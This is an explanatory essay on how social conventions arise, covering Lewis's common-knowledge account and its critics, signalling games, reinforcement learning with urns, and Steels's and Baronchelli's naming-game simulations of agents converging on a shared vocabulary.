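# How Conventions Emerge Among Simulated Agents Through Label Matching and Reinforcement Learning, and the Limits of That Account

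## What is a convention, and how could agents arrive at one?

A convention is a regularity that people follow because others follow it, where a different regularity would have served as well. Keeping to the right on American roads is a convention, and so is the English use of the sound "big" for large things. Philosophers have long asked how a group arrives at such a regularity when nobody has decreed it. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have also studied this question with computer simulations, in which simple programs called agents meet in pairs, trade words and adjust their vocabularies a little after each meeting. Often the whole population ends up with one shared vocabulary that no one designed. Whether people arrive at their conventions in the same way is harder to establish.

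### The two marks of a convention

The psychologists Robert Hawkins and Robert Goldstone (2016) identify two features of conventions in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*. A convention is arbitrary, meaning that at least one alternative would be equally acceptable if everyone adopted it. It is also self-maintaining, meaning that people keep conforming as long as they expect others to.

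Driving has both marks. Swedes drove on the left until 1967 and have driven on the right since. A driver in Ohio keeps right mainly because the oncoming cars will. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in *Convention* (1969) that a fine for driving on the left gives each driver a second reason to keep right, but that a driver who expected everyone else to drive on the left would do so too, despite the fine. Words work the same way. W. V. Quine remarked in the foreword to Lewis's book that "big" could just as well have meant "small", but a single English speaker would gain nothing by swapping the two, because listeners would misunderstand.

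Much regular or coordinated behaviour lacks one of the marks of a convention. Everybody sleeps, but sleeping isn't a convention because there is no alternative to it. Pedestrians in a crowded market avoid one another, but they do it by dodging each time, without a settled rule to follow.

A convention can be arbitrary even if the alternatives are not all equally good. In Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. Having the called party or the older person ring back would also have worked, though either rule would have been slightly less convenient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), some philosophers go further and treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a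 solution was to emerge and to last.

*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view in philosophy. The account requires more than the two marks. In his first, rough definition, a regularity is a convention when everyone in a population conforms to it in some recurring situation, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. His refined version adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

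This matters for the simulations because most simulated agents have no real expectations or preferences, so on a strict reading of Lewis they could not be party to a convention, however they behaved. Lewis accepted the same consequence for a child who follows the regularities of a language without any reason for doing so. A thinner definition keeps the two marks but requires no particular psychology. Ruth Millikan's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia lists among the rivals to Lewis's, comes close to it. She holds that a convention is a pattern people reproduce largely because of precedent, and that unreflective conformism would be enough to sustain one. Anyone asking whether agents without expectations can form a convention has to start from the thinner definition, because Lewis's rules it out in advance.

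### Coordination problems

The Oberlin telephone example shows the kind of problem conventions usually solve. If both people call back, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, neither gets a call. This is a coordination problem because each person does best by making the choice that fits the other's, and two combinations fit.

Lewis made the idea exact using the concept of an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody would have done better by acting differently alone. In a coordination equilibrium, nobody would have done better if any one person, themselves or someone else, had acted differently. A coordination problem is a situation in which the parties' interests mostly coincide and there are at least two strict coordination equilibria, meaning ones in which each party would lose by switching alone.

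People who understand their situation and each other can usually reason their way to a single good outcome, but when two outcomes are equally good, reasoning about the situation can't tell them which to choose. Suppose two friends want to have dinner together and don't care which of two restaurants they go to, but can't get in touch beforehand. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made the most ambitious attempt to derive the right choice from rationality alone, and their theory has each friend choose at random, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. With even odds, the friends would miss each other half the time.

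People often solve this by agreeing in advance. They could not have chosen the first words of a language that way, because they would have needed a language to agree in. Bertrand Russell made fun of the idea by imagining a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders" meeting to decide what to call a cow.

### The smallest signalling game

Lewis studied words through a simple coordination problem, the signalling game. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and must choose the act that fits the state. His example was the sexton of the Boston church who hung lanterns in the belfry so that Paul Revere would know how the British soldiers were coming. In Lewis's version, the soldiers can come by land, come by sea or stay at home. Leaving out the last state gives the smallest game that still poses a problem, with two equally likely states (land or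 sea), two signals (one lantern or two) and two acts (warn people of an attack by land, or by sea). Both players win if the warning is right and lose if it is wrong.

Before any code exists, neither lantern signal means anything. The sexton has four possible rules. Two use a different signal for each state, and two ignore the state and always hang the same number of lanterns. Revere also has four possible rules. The table gives the share of nights on which each pair of rules succeeds.

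| Sexton's rule | Revere reads one as land, two as sea | Revere reads one as sea, two as land | Revere always warns of land | Revere always warns of sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Only two of the sixteen pairings never fail. These are the game's two signalling systems, in which both sides match each signal to a different meaning. In one system, one lantern means land and two mean sea, and in the other the meanings are reversed. Both systems have the two marks of a convention, since neither is better than the other, and once the players are using one, either would lose by changing alone.

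The table also shows how well players do if each picks a rule blindly and sticks to it. Two pairings always succeed, two always fail, and twelve succeed half the time, so the average over all sixteen is exactly one half, though an unlucky pair may be stuck with rules that make every warning wrong. Players who choose afresh at random every night also succeed half the time. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal* (2009), count eight ways a single round can go with two states, two signals and two acts, and four of the eight are wins. Learning therefore has to do better than one half. In a larger game with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, guessing succeeds only a third of the time, as Barrett (2006) observes in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*.

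In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, Freeborn (2025) expresses the same gap in bits. Before learning, the signals carry no information about the state. In a signalling system, each signal carries one bit, exactly enough to identify which of two equally likely states holds.

Argiento and colleagues mention an easy solution for two players with fixed roles, in which the sender picks one code arbitrarily and never changes it, and the receiver eventually conforms. This solution doesn't carry over to a speech community, where everyone both speaks and listens, partners keep changing, and nobody is assigned to keep their code fixed while others adapt.

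### Agents that adjust

Lewis's players solve the problem by reasoning about one another from common knowledge. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts how the philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced that reasoning with natural selection or simple learning, and the simulations take a similar approach. Each agent has a store of links between words and meanings, usually with a score for each link's strength. The program picks two agents at random, makes one the speaker and the other the hearer, and gives the speaker something to talk about. The speaker uses its strongest word for that thing, and the hearer looks the word up in its own store. An update rule then changes one or both stores, and the program picks another pair. In the simulations that the computer scientist Luc Steels describes in *The Origins of Ontologies and Communication Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems* (1998), the stores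 start out empty, and no agent can inspect another's store or observe the group as a whole.

Nearly everything depends on the update rule, and there are two basic kinds.

In label matching, the hearer learns what the speaker meant and adopts the speaker's word for it. Suppose the hearer has been calling a hare "gavu", and the speaker says "toma" and points at a hare. The hearer stores "toma" as a word for hares, or strengthens it if it is already stored, and becomes more likely to say "toma" itself. A word can therefore spread even when communication fails because the hearer doesn't know it. Psychologists call this "alignment", which here means matching a partner's language, not giving AI systems the right goals.

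In reinforcement learning an agent finds out only whether the exchange worked. Choices that led to success become more likely and, in some versions, choices that led to failure become less likely. The standard picture uses urns. The sexton has an urn for land and an urn for sea, and each starts with one ball marked "one lantern" and one marked "two lanterns". Revere has an urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball marked "land" and one marked "sea". Each round, the players draw from the relevant urns and act on what they draw. They then put the balls back, and only if the exchange succeeded does each player add another ball of the same kind.

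The first success changes rather little. Suppose the soldiers come by land, the sexton draws "one lantern" and Revere draws "land". The sexton will now hang one lantern on land nights with probability 2/3, and Revere will read one lantern as land with probability 2/3. The chance of success on the next land night is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18,

or about 61 per cent. On a sea night it has fallen to 5/12, about 42 per cent, because the sexton is still as likely as not to hang one lantern and Revere now leans towards reading that as land. Averaged over both kinds of night, success has gone from 50 per cent to a little over 51. The players have started to lean towards one of the two signalling systems, though only just.

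Label matching is fast because it assumes the hearer can learn the speaker's meaning by some other route, such as pointing or a shared view of the scene. That is a large assumption, since two agents who can point and be understood have already solved part of the problem of communication. Reinforcement assumes only that both agents register a common success or failure, but each exchange gives them less information. With ten possible meanings, a failed exchange shows that one guess was wrong and leaves nine others open, and the basic urn learner doesn't use even that information.

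Models often combine label matching with reinforcement. Steels's agents can adopt an unfamiliar word from a speaker, which is label matching, but they also raise a word's score after a success and lower it after a misunderstanding, which is reinforcement. When such a population converges, it takes further work to tell which mechanism was responsible.

### Two claims

The simulations are relevant to two claims that are easy to confuse. The possibility claim is that simple local adjustment can produce a convention. The explanation claim is that people form conventions this way.

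A model is enough to establish the possibility claim if it converges reliably and its agents really lack what they are supposed to lack. The second condition can be hard to meet. An agent with unlimited memory that has met everyone in a small population many times has in effect surveyed the group, even if no line of the program mentions the group. A model that meets both conditions is strong evidence against the view that conventions require something more, because one clear case without a supposed requirement shows that it isn't necessary. The psychologist Dale Barr (2004), in *Establishing conventional communication systems*, used simulations in this way against the view that common knowledge is necessary. He carefully described convergence as "a possible by-product of interaction".

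It doesn't follow that people do without common knowledge. Barr compares language users to a flock of birds, citing Craig Reynolds's 1987 demonstration that simulated birds flock if each adjusts to the speed and heading of its neighbours. This result shows that a flock needs no leader, but we would have to observe real starlings to learn whether they follow the same rule.

Testing the explanation claim requires evidence from people in situations where the rival accounts predict different behaviour. Such evidence is hard to get, because a person who copies the last word she heard and a person who works out what her partner expects will both say "toma" next. Their behaviour differs in other situations, such as when a stranger replaces the familiar partner, or when two people have to coordinate on a signal with no past exchange to copy. The experiments so far don't all support the same account.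 The Stanford Encyclopedia cites signalling games in small groups where people's behaviour fits a model that assumes very little rationality. It also cites work on conversation in which a model of people reasoning about particular partners accounts for patterns that are otherwise hard to explain.

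## Why were conventions thought to need common knowledge?

According to Lewis, a woman who says "toma" to mean a hare relies both on what she expects of her listener and on what her listener expects of her. He concluded that a convention must be common knowledge among the people who follow it. It may not be enough for each of them to know the rule, as a thought experiment about a classroom shows.

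### When everyone knows and coordination still fails

In *Common Knowledge* (2017), the philosopher Harvey Lederman borrows an example from Daniel Greco. A professor asks her students to write down the name of a US state without conferring. Each student gets $10, but only if they all write the same state and it isn't the one they are in. Before handing out the paper, she tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine, so the students will probably all write "Maine".

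Now suppose she whispers the same fact to each student and adds that she isn't telling anyone else. Each student knows as much about the professor as before, but has no reason to think the others are thinking of Maine, so the class will probably lose the money.

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when every member knows it. After the whispers, it is mutual knowledge that the professor comes from Maine. If the professor then whispers to each student that she is telling everyone, but that nobody else knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows. But each student believes that the others think only they know, and so still has no reason to expect them to write "Maine". If E stands for "everyone knows that", the first set of whispers establishes E(Maine) and the second establishes E(E(Maine)). Common knowledge is the infinite series E(Maine), E(E(Maine)), E(E(E(Maine))) and so on.

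An announcement can create common knowledge without telling anybody anything new. In a puzzle from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), friends are eating spare ribs. Suppose there are three friends, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark, and Cathy and Mark have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face, but everyone can see at least one messy face. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring, but at the second, Cathy and Mark both reach for a napkin.

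Before the announcement, Cathy couldn't rule out that her own face was clean. If it was, Mark would have seen two clean faces and wouldn't have known that anyone was messy. Once the cook has spoken, Cathy knows that Mark knows someone is messy. So when he sits still at the first ring, she can infer that he sees a messy face, which must be hers.

The classroom example is a weaker argument for the endless series than it first appears. As Lederman points out, whispers about whispers soon become hard to follow, and people in one set of experiments were close to chance at remembering reports with six nested states of mind. Students might fail at the fifth level because they are confused, or suspect that the others are, rather than because the sixth level is missing. The example makes a good case that one level of knowledge is too few, but it doesn't show whether three or four would be enough.

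### Lewis's argument

Lewis's case for common knowledge begins with a person whose choice depends on what they expect someone else to do. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work Lewis built on, imagined a couple, here called Liz and Robert, who lose each other in a department store. Robert should go to whichever floor he thinks Liz is most likely to choose.

Liz chooses the same way. Where she goes depends on where she thinks Robert will go, so he can't predict her choice without some view of what she expects him to do. Her expectations depend in turn on what she thinks he expects her to do. Each expectation depends on another one a level up, and nothing about the shop itself gives them a starting point.

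Lewis found the starting point in facts that make one choice stand out to both people, and above all in precedent. Suppose Liz and Robert have lost each other five times before and have always met at the coffee bar. Lewis needed only a few assumptions about this history:

- Both of them have reason to believe that it happened.
- It gives each of them reason to believe that the other has reason to believe it happened, since they were both there.
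- It gives each of them reason to believe that they will both go to the coffee bar this time.
- Each has reason to believe that the other draws the same conclusions from it.

Robert then has reason to believe that they will both go to the coffee bar. He also has reason to believe that Liz remembers the same history and draws the same conclusion, so he has reason to believe that she has reason to believe it too. He can expect Liz to reason the same way about him, which gives him reason to believe that she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe it. The series can continue indefinitely, and every level follows from one shared history and four assumptions.

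So far the argument covers only two people who have dealt with each other before, but a language also has to work between people who have never met. In a town of 10,000 there are almost 50 million possible pairs, and nobody talks to more than a small share of the other residents. Lewis extended the argument to strangers by claiming that a person who has often seen a problem solved in a certain way, and has rarely or never seen that way fail, "is entitled to expect his neighbors to have had the same experience".

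This step matters most when a convention has to hold across a whole population. If our speaker has used "toma" successfully with 200 people, she can reasonably expect it to work with a stranger. She can also expect that the stranger has had similar conversations and so expects "toma" from her. The two need only recognise each other as members of the same community. Barr calls common knowledge a surrogate for direct interaction. A theory without common knowledge has to explain in some other way why two strangers' words already match.

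Lewis had another reason for including common knowledge in his definition of convention. Suppose Robert goes to the second floor only because he thinks that Liz always goes there mindlessly, and Liz goes there because she thinks the same of him. They meet every time, but each is wrong about the other, and Lewis denied that they have a convention. The same mistake can occur one level up, if each thinks that the other acts for reasons but wrongly believes that the other sees them as mindless. Common knowledge rules out the mistake at every level. Lewis kept the requirement when he revised his account in 1975, and *Defining convention*, a course page on the later version, lists it among the conditions.

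Why Lewis defined convention in terms of common knowledge is a separate question from how people such as Liz and Robert manage to coordinate. Someone could reject his definition and still think that common knowledge explains most successful coordination, or accept the definition and think that people often coordinate without having a convention in his sense.

### Common ground in conversation

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall (1981) applied this way of thinking to conversation. As Barr recounts it, they asked how a listener works out what a speaker means by a definite description such as "the movie playing at the Roxy".

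Suppose the Roxy has replaced a western with a comedy, and Ann and Bob have each found this out separately. Ann asks Bob whether he has seen the movie playing at the Roxy. If Bob thinks Ann missed the change, he will take her to mean the western, so the reference fails even though both of them know the comedy is showing. Requiring Bob to know that Ann knows would help here, but one can then invent another case in which he does know this and Ann doesn't realise it.

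Clark and Marshall concluded that speakers and listeners can be sure of success only if they rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they believe they share. Knowledge of conventions is a large part of it, since Ann is also counting on Bob to understand "movie" as she does. In an example from Geurts (2024), Betty can tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow by e-mailing them separately or by sending one message addressed to both. The men learn the same thing either way, but only the joint message makes it common ground.

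Clark and Marshall wanted a guarantee, but most conversations don't need one. Bob may simply assume, correctly, that Ann means the film that is on. Lederman notes that linguists and philosophers usually take common ground to be roughly what the participants commonly know, but that few have argued for this, and that something weaker might explain how people talk.

Clark doubted that anyone has an endless series of beliefs in their head, because that would take an infinitely large mind. Lederman finds this objection weak because he thinks he has infinitely many beliefs himself. For every whole number above zero, he believes that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly that many times. He can presumably hold all these beliefs because they follow from the simpler belief that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus. The objection has even less force against Lewis's version, because his series consists of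 things people have reason to believe, whether or not they ever think about them.

### Messages that never add up

A more serious difficulty is how people could come to have common knowledge at all. Computer scientists discuss this as the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped with the enemy between them. If both attack, they are certain to win, but a general who attacks alone will suffer badly. The first general sends a messenger to propose an attack. The enemy may catch the messenger, so the second general sends one back to confirm. The second general can't tell whether this messenger got through, so the first general has to confirm the confirmation, and so on. Each safe arrival adds a level of knowledge, but no number of arrivals produces common knowledge.

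If generals who reason perfectly need common knowledge before they attack, they will never attack. In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) conclude more generally that common knowledge is necessary for perfect coordination. Most people, however, would settle for a very good chance of coordinating.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein turned the problem into the e-mail game (1989), in which even a very good chance of coordinating seems out of reach. In the version Lederman presents, a fair coin decides whether Alice and Bob face a good opportunity or a bad one. Each can play safe, which always scores 0, or take a risk. If the opportunity is good and both take the risk, each gains 1. Anyone who takes the risk alone, or when the opportunity is bad, loses 2. Only Alice sees the coin. If the opportunity is good, her computer e-mails Bob's, his replies automatically,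 and the two keep confirming until a message is lost. Each message has the same small chance of being lost.

A player should take the risk only if more than two-thirds sure that the other will. If Bob has received nothing, the opportunity is probably bad, so he plays safe. If Alice has sent one message and heard nothing back, either her message or Bob's reply was lost. Her message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because Bob's computer replies only if her message arrives. She is therefore less than half sure that Bob received anything, and she knows that he plays safe if he didn't, so she plays safe too. The same reasoning then applies to Bob when he has sent one reply and heard no more, and so on for any number of messages, so they still play safe after seventeen each.

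Some philosophers have taken this as evidence that coordination depends on common knowledge. Rubinstein himself found the result counterintuitive, since most people would expect Alice and Bob to take the risk long before the seventeenth message. In *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (2008) gives an everyday example. Alice texts Bob to suggest meeting in the coffee shop at noon, Bob texts back "OK", and they usually both turn up, although Bob never finds out whether his "OK" arrived.

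Binmore traces Rubinstein's result to the automatic replies. He and Larry Samuelson changed the game so that the players could choose whether to reply, and found many equilibria in which the players coordinate, including one in which a proposal and an "OK" are enough. In the automatic game, silence is a sign that a message has been lost. If nobody expects an answer to "OK", Bob learns nothing from the silence after it, and if one message in a hundred is lost, he can be 99 per cent sure that his got through. With Lederman's payoffs, taking the risk is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 to him, against 0 for playing safe.

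In other equilibria, the players need a long string of confirmations. Binmore compares these to the end of a dinner party, when guests and host keep assuring each other that it is all right to leave. How many messages are enough is therefore itself a convention. Binmore and Samuelson show that people who share such a habit can coordinate without common knowledge of the plan, but they don't explain how people came to share it.

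### Settling for nearly common knowledge

A defender of Lewis can also require less than common knowledge. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) replaced knowledge with belief of at least a given strength. A group has common p-belief in a fact if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on.

Suppose that Alice's computer sends one message and Bob's never replies. If the message arrives, Bob is certain that it has and Alice is 99 per cent sure. Both understand the set-up, so they have common 0.99-belief that the message arrived, and they can safely take the risk. This one message helps them more than the seventeen confirmations in Rubinstein's game, which gave the players many levels of certainty but left each in real doubt about the last message. That doubt was enough to stop them from taking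 the risk.

In later work described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lederman draws the more radical lesson that the generals' failure to attack is a product of the model. Rubinstein's proof assumes common knowledge that both players are perfectly rational. Lederman regards this assumption as a simplification that keeps the mathematics manageable and is generally false of real people. Without it, if Alice thinks it likely enough that Bob will take the risk regardless, she should take it too.

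Common p-belief works well as a reply when only two people are involved, but it becomes more fragile as the group grows. If each of 1,000 people has an independent 99 per cent chance of having picked up a convention, the chance that all of them have is about 1 in 23,000. But Lewis allowed for exceptions, and at least 950 of the 1,000 will almost certainly have picked it up. A speaker addressing one stranger needs even less, only a good chance that the stranger has picked it up.

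### Can a whole society have common knowledge?

Binmore's most damaging objection is also about size. In the standard formal theory of knowledge, a fact becomes common knowledge only through a public event, one that can't occur without everyone knowing it has. The professor's announcement was a public event for her class, and eye contact is one for two people. Binmore guesses that large numbers of people never observe one another observing something. Yet French speakers understand one another and American drivers keep right. He argues that if conventions had to be common knowledge, almost none of the ones societies rely on would qualify. He thinks allowing exceptions or using common p-belief doesn't remove the difficulty, because the weaker belief would still have to be common to the whole society.

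He thinks that conventions usually come from trial and error instead. Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common rhythm without any promise. Binmore adds birds, which learn their songs from older birds and use them in choosing mates without any common knowledge. He also describes a bargaining experiment in which groups of people played ten rounds against robots that steered each group towards a particular division of money, then thirty rounds against one another. Each group settled on a stable division, though not all on the same one, and people tended to call their own group's division fair. This is good evidence that repeated play can establish a convention without an announcement, but weaker evidence that expectations played no part, because the players had already seen ten rounds go one way, which gave them a precedent of just the kind Lewis described.

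Lewis has a partial answer to the objection about public events. The theorem concerns knowledge, which must be true, but Lewis was describing reasons to believe, which can mislead. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because there was no assurance that what it referred to would be knowledge, or even true. A driver has excellent reason to believe that other Americans have seen what she has seen on the roads, although she has never watched them see it. If her reasons don't have to amount to knowledge, a society can have common reason to believe that people keep right without ever having gathered for an announcement.

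Other objections still apply after the change of wording. Lederman has argued that even ideal reasoners looking at the same thing never reach common knowledge or common belief. If Alice and Bob see a toy boat with a 300 cm mast, they seem to have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But eyesight is inexact. For all Alice can tell, the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, then for all he could tell it would look 298 cm tall to her, and similar steps lead all the way down to 100 cm. The philosopher Daniel Immerman replies that the steps fail if people know that there is a gap, for instance because someone has stolen all the masts between 100 and 300 cm. Driving seems to have such a gap, because nothing lies between left and right. But how widespread a word is comes in degrees, and each speaker estimates it from a different sample, so Lederman's argument may apply better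 there.

The weaker wording also makes it harder to explain why people conform, because a reason to believe something can't make people conform if nobody ever thinks about it. If Lewis's levels are only conclusions that a person could reach if asked, they may justify her in saying "toma" to a stranger while something much simpler, such as habit, causes her to say it. Barr's simulations suggest that a simpler cause can be enough, because his agents end up with matching words although they have no view of the community.

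The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention gives another case, which the weaker wording doesn't obviously handle. Lewis's full definition requires common knowledge that some alternative would have worked. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. He argued that its words are still conventional, although its members don't know that they could have spoken differently.

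Precedent has also been criticized. Margaret Gilbert objects that a person has no reason to choose an option because it stands out unless others can be relied on to choose it too. The economist Robert Sugden raises a related worry about how people learn from the past. If a partner has always said "toma", one can infer that she always will, or that she says "toma" until Friday and "gavu" afterwards. The second inference is bizarre, but it fits the record up to Friday just as well. People who coordinate by learning from experience must therefore already agree on which patterns to expect to continue, which Sugden sees as a new coordination problem.

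His worry applies to Lewis's rivals as much as to Lewis. Sugden thinks that nearly all existing models of learning take the agreement for granted, and that a full explanation needs something like Lewis's idea that certain patterns stand out to everyone. In a typical simulation, the agreement comes from the programmer, who gives every agent the same update rule.

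## How do agents that copy each other's labels reach one vocabulary?

The update rule that a programmer gives every agent can be very short. Luc Steels wrote one of the earliest in 1995, for agents that needed names for one another and words for directions, and described it in *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (1996). He and a group of physicists later reduced the idea to four steps, which let them work out mathematically how long a population takes to agree and what the agreement depends on.

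### Agents on a grid

Steels's agents occupy points on a grid and all face north. Each can see whether another agent is in front of it, behind it or level with it, and whether that agent is to the left, to the right or on the same line. At the start they have no words for these six relations and no names for each other, so a group of five must agree on words for eleven meanings.

For each dialogue, the program picks two agents at random and a target for them to talk about, which is also an agent and may be one of the two. A full dialogue has four steps:

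1. The first agent points at the target.
2. It identifies the target in words, with either a name or a description such as "in front of me, to the left".
3. The second agent replies with its own name or description for the target it has understood.
4. The first agent answers yes or no.

In some dialogues the program leaves out the pointing, and the agents have only words to go on.

Each agent has at most one word for each meaning and records every use of it as a success or a failure. When the hearer has seen someone point at the target, the use succeeds if the hearer has the same word for it. If the hearer doesn't know the word, the use fails. Through label matching, a hearer with no word of its own for the target then adopts the speaker's, while one that already has a different word keeps it for the time being. When nobody has pointed, the hearer can't check its interpretation, and the use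 counts as a success as long as the word means something to it. An agent with no word for its topic usually stays silent, but with probability 0.05 it invents a syllable such as "mi".

An agent considers changing a word only after five uses. If x is the share of those uses that succeeded, the probability of a change is

1 / (1 + e^(5.67 × (x − 0.49)))

where 5.67 is the tangent of 80 degrees, the angle Steels chose to set the steepness of the curve. He treated the two extremes separately: a word that failed every time is always up for change, and a word that worked every time never is.

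| Successes in five uses | Probability of change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0 |

An agent that changes its label can adopt the one the speaker used in their latest conversation. Its record of success determines when it drops its old label.

Steels followed five agents, numbered 21 to 25, that started with empty vocabularies. The first word he shows is "mi", which agent 21 invented as a name for agent 25 in the thirtieth conversation. After 200 conversations, the group had four competing names for each of three members and no name for agent 21. Only "ga", a name for agent 22, had as many as three users, and agents soon used it in the first successful conversation. By 500 conversations, all five agents were calling agent 21 "ti".

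By about 1,000 conversations, at least 80 per cent were succeeding. The agents were still split three to two over the word for "side" and over the name of agent 25, and one agent had no word for "left". They took about 3,000 conversations to settle the last meaning, partly because a word can spread only when its meaning happens to come up.

Steels then added a sixth agent with no vocabulary. After 300 more conversations, it shared eight of the group's eleven words, lacked two, and used its own word for agent 21. He expected such private words to die out, because no other agent understands them. The newcomer and two of the others were already using "re" as the newcomer's name, and the group's average success had hardly changed.

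A shared vocabulary can also break down if newcomers arrive too quickly. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes a later simulation that began with twenty agents who already shared words for twenty meanings. One newcomer every 1,000 games did no lasting harm. One every 100 games lowered success to about 70 per cent, and the vocabulary began to break up. At one every 50 games, it fell apart. If newcomers then arrived more slowly, the group would settle on a new vocabulary rather than return to the old one.

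### Why a successful word is hard to dislodge

Suppose all five agents have a name for the same target and meet at random. An agent that shares its name with only one of the other four succeeds in a quarter of its conversations. Its chance of changing the name, averaged over the possible results of five uses, is about 77 per cent. An agent that shares its name with three others succeeds in three quarters of its conversations, and its chance of changing the name is about 22 per cent.

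When an agent gives up a rare name for a common one, the common name becomes more likely to succeed for everyone who already uses it. In *Language as a complex adaptive system* (2000), Steels calls this a positive feedback loop between use and success, and compares it to the way ants settle on a path between their nest and food. At first no name has an advantage, so small accidents, such as who talks to whom, decide which one becomes more common.

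The loop rewards agents for being understood, which doesn't require them to prefer the same word. In the later simulations, an agent can store several words for one meaning, and a success raises the score of the word used and lowers the scores of its competitors. Steels found that twenty agents with twenty meanings understood each other more than 95 per cent of the time after about 5,000 games, but agreement on which word to prefer lagged behind. Similarly, an American who says "sidewalk" can understand "pavement". Once every agent understands every synonym, there are no more failures to make agents change their preferences, and the more common word gains only because it is used more often.

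### The minimal naming game

Steels's first agents combine pointing, copying, counting and a curve. To find out how little is enough, Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, removed the curve and the scores. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli led the work and Steels was one of the group. Their minimal naming game is simple enough that experimenters have since had people, and then language models, play versions of it. Every agent starts with an empty list of words for a single object, and the program repeats these steps:

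1. Pick two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a word chosen at random from its list. If the list is empty, it invents a new word and stores it.
3. If the hearer has the word on its list, the exchange succeeds, and both agents delete all their other words.
4. If the hearer doesn't have the word, the exchange fails, and the hearer adds the word to its list.

Simulating a single object is enough as long as no two objects ever get the same name, because the words for each object then develop separately. The table shows a short run with four agents.

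| Exchange | Result | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A says "ba" to B | fails | ba | ba | none | none |
| C says "ku" to D | fails | ba | ba | ku | ku |
| A says "ba" to C | fails | ba | ba | ku, ba | ku |
| C says "ba" to B | succeeds | ba | ba | ba | ku |
| A says "ba" to D | fails | ba | ba | ba | ku, ba |
| B says "ba" to D | succeeds | ba | ba | ba | ba |

In the fourth exchange, C could just as easily have said "ku". B would then have stored it, three agents would have known each word, and the group might have ended up with "ku". No agent counts how many others use a word.

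Step 4 is label matching. Step 3 is a drastic kind of reinforcement, because a single success wipes out every rival word.

### Why the more common word wins

Suppose only "ba" and "ku" are left, so each agent knows one or both. When an agent that knows only "ba" meets one that knows only "ku", the hearer learns the speaker's word. Either agent may be the speaker, so neither word gains on average. Two agents that know both words are equally likely to settle on either.

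That leaves meetings between an agent that knows both words and an agent that knows only "ba". Half the time, the two-word agent is the hearer, hears "ba" and drops "ku". A quarter of the time it speaks and happens to say "ba", with the same result. In the remaining quarter it says "ku", and its partner becomes a two-word agent. The average gain for "ba" is therefore

½ + ¼ − ¼ = ½

of an agent per meeting. Meetings with agents that know only "ku" favour "ku" by the same amount. Whichever word has more agents to itself has more of these meetings and pulls further ahead.

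Agreement depends on agents deleting the losing words. By the same count, if they do this after only a fraction β of their successes, the gain per meeting becomes ¾β − ¼, which is positive only when β is above one third. Below that, a lead shrinks and both words stay in use. In *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, Baronchelli (2016) reports this switch from agreement to lasting division, and finds that still more words survive as agents become less willing to delete them.

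The gain also depends on which agent deletes. If only the hearer deletes, the gain is ½ − ¼ = ¼, which is smaller but still positive. If only the speaker deletes, it is ¼ − ¼ = 0, and a leading word has no systematic advantage. This fits the simulations Baronchelli describes. Populations in which only hearers delete take about as long to converge, for a given size, as those playing the ordinary game, while populations in which only speakers delete are much slower.

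### How long agreement takes

When any agent can talk to any other, the number of conversations needed for convergence grows as N^(3/2), where N is the population size. Doubling the population multiplies the total number of conversations by about 2.8 and the number per agent by about 1.4. *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels, 2008) reports a run in which 10,000 agents converged after about 1.3 million conversations, with each agent taking part in about 260.

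For most of that time, the agents' lists of words keep growing. An agent invents a word only if it speaks before anyone has spoken to it. About half the agents do, so about N/2 different words enter circulation. Almost every early exchange fails and adds a word to an agent's list. The total number of words on the lists peaks when successful exchanges delete words as fast as failed ones add them.

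Suppose each agent then knows k words. A hearer knows a given word with a probability of about k divided by N/2, or 2k/N. A failure adds one word, and a success deletes about 2k. Failures are still far more common than successes, so the two balance when

1 ≈ (2k/N) × 2k, which gives k ≈ √N / 2.

The calculation is rough because it treats all words as equally widespread, but the simulations confirm that the number of names each agent must store grows with the square root of the population. In a population of 10,000, each agent has to store dozens of names for one object before it can forget all but one, and there is no upper limit as the population grows. Barr objected to earlier simulations that gave agents this kind of unlimited memory.

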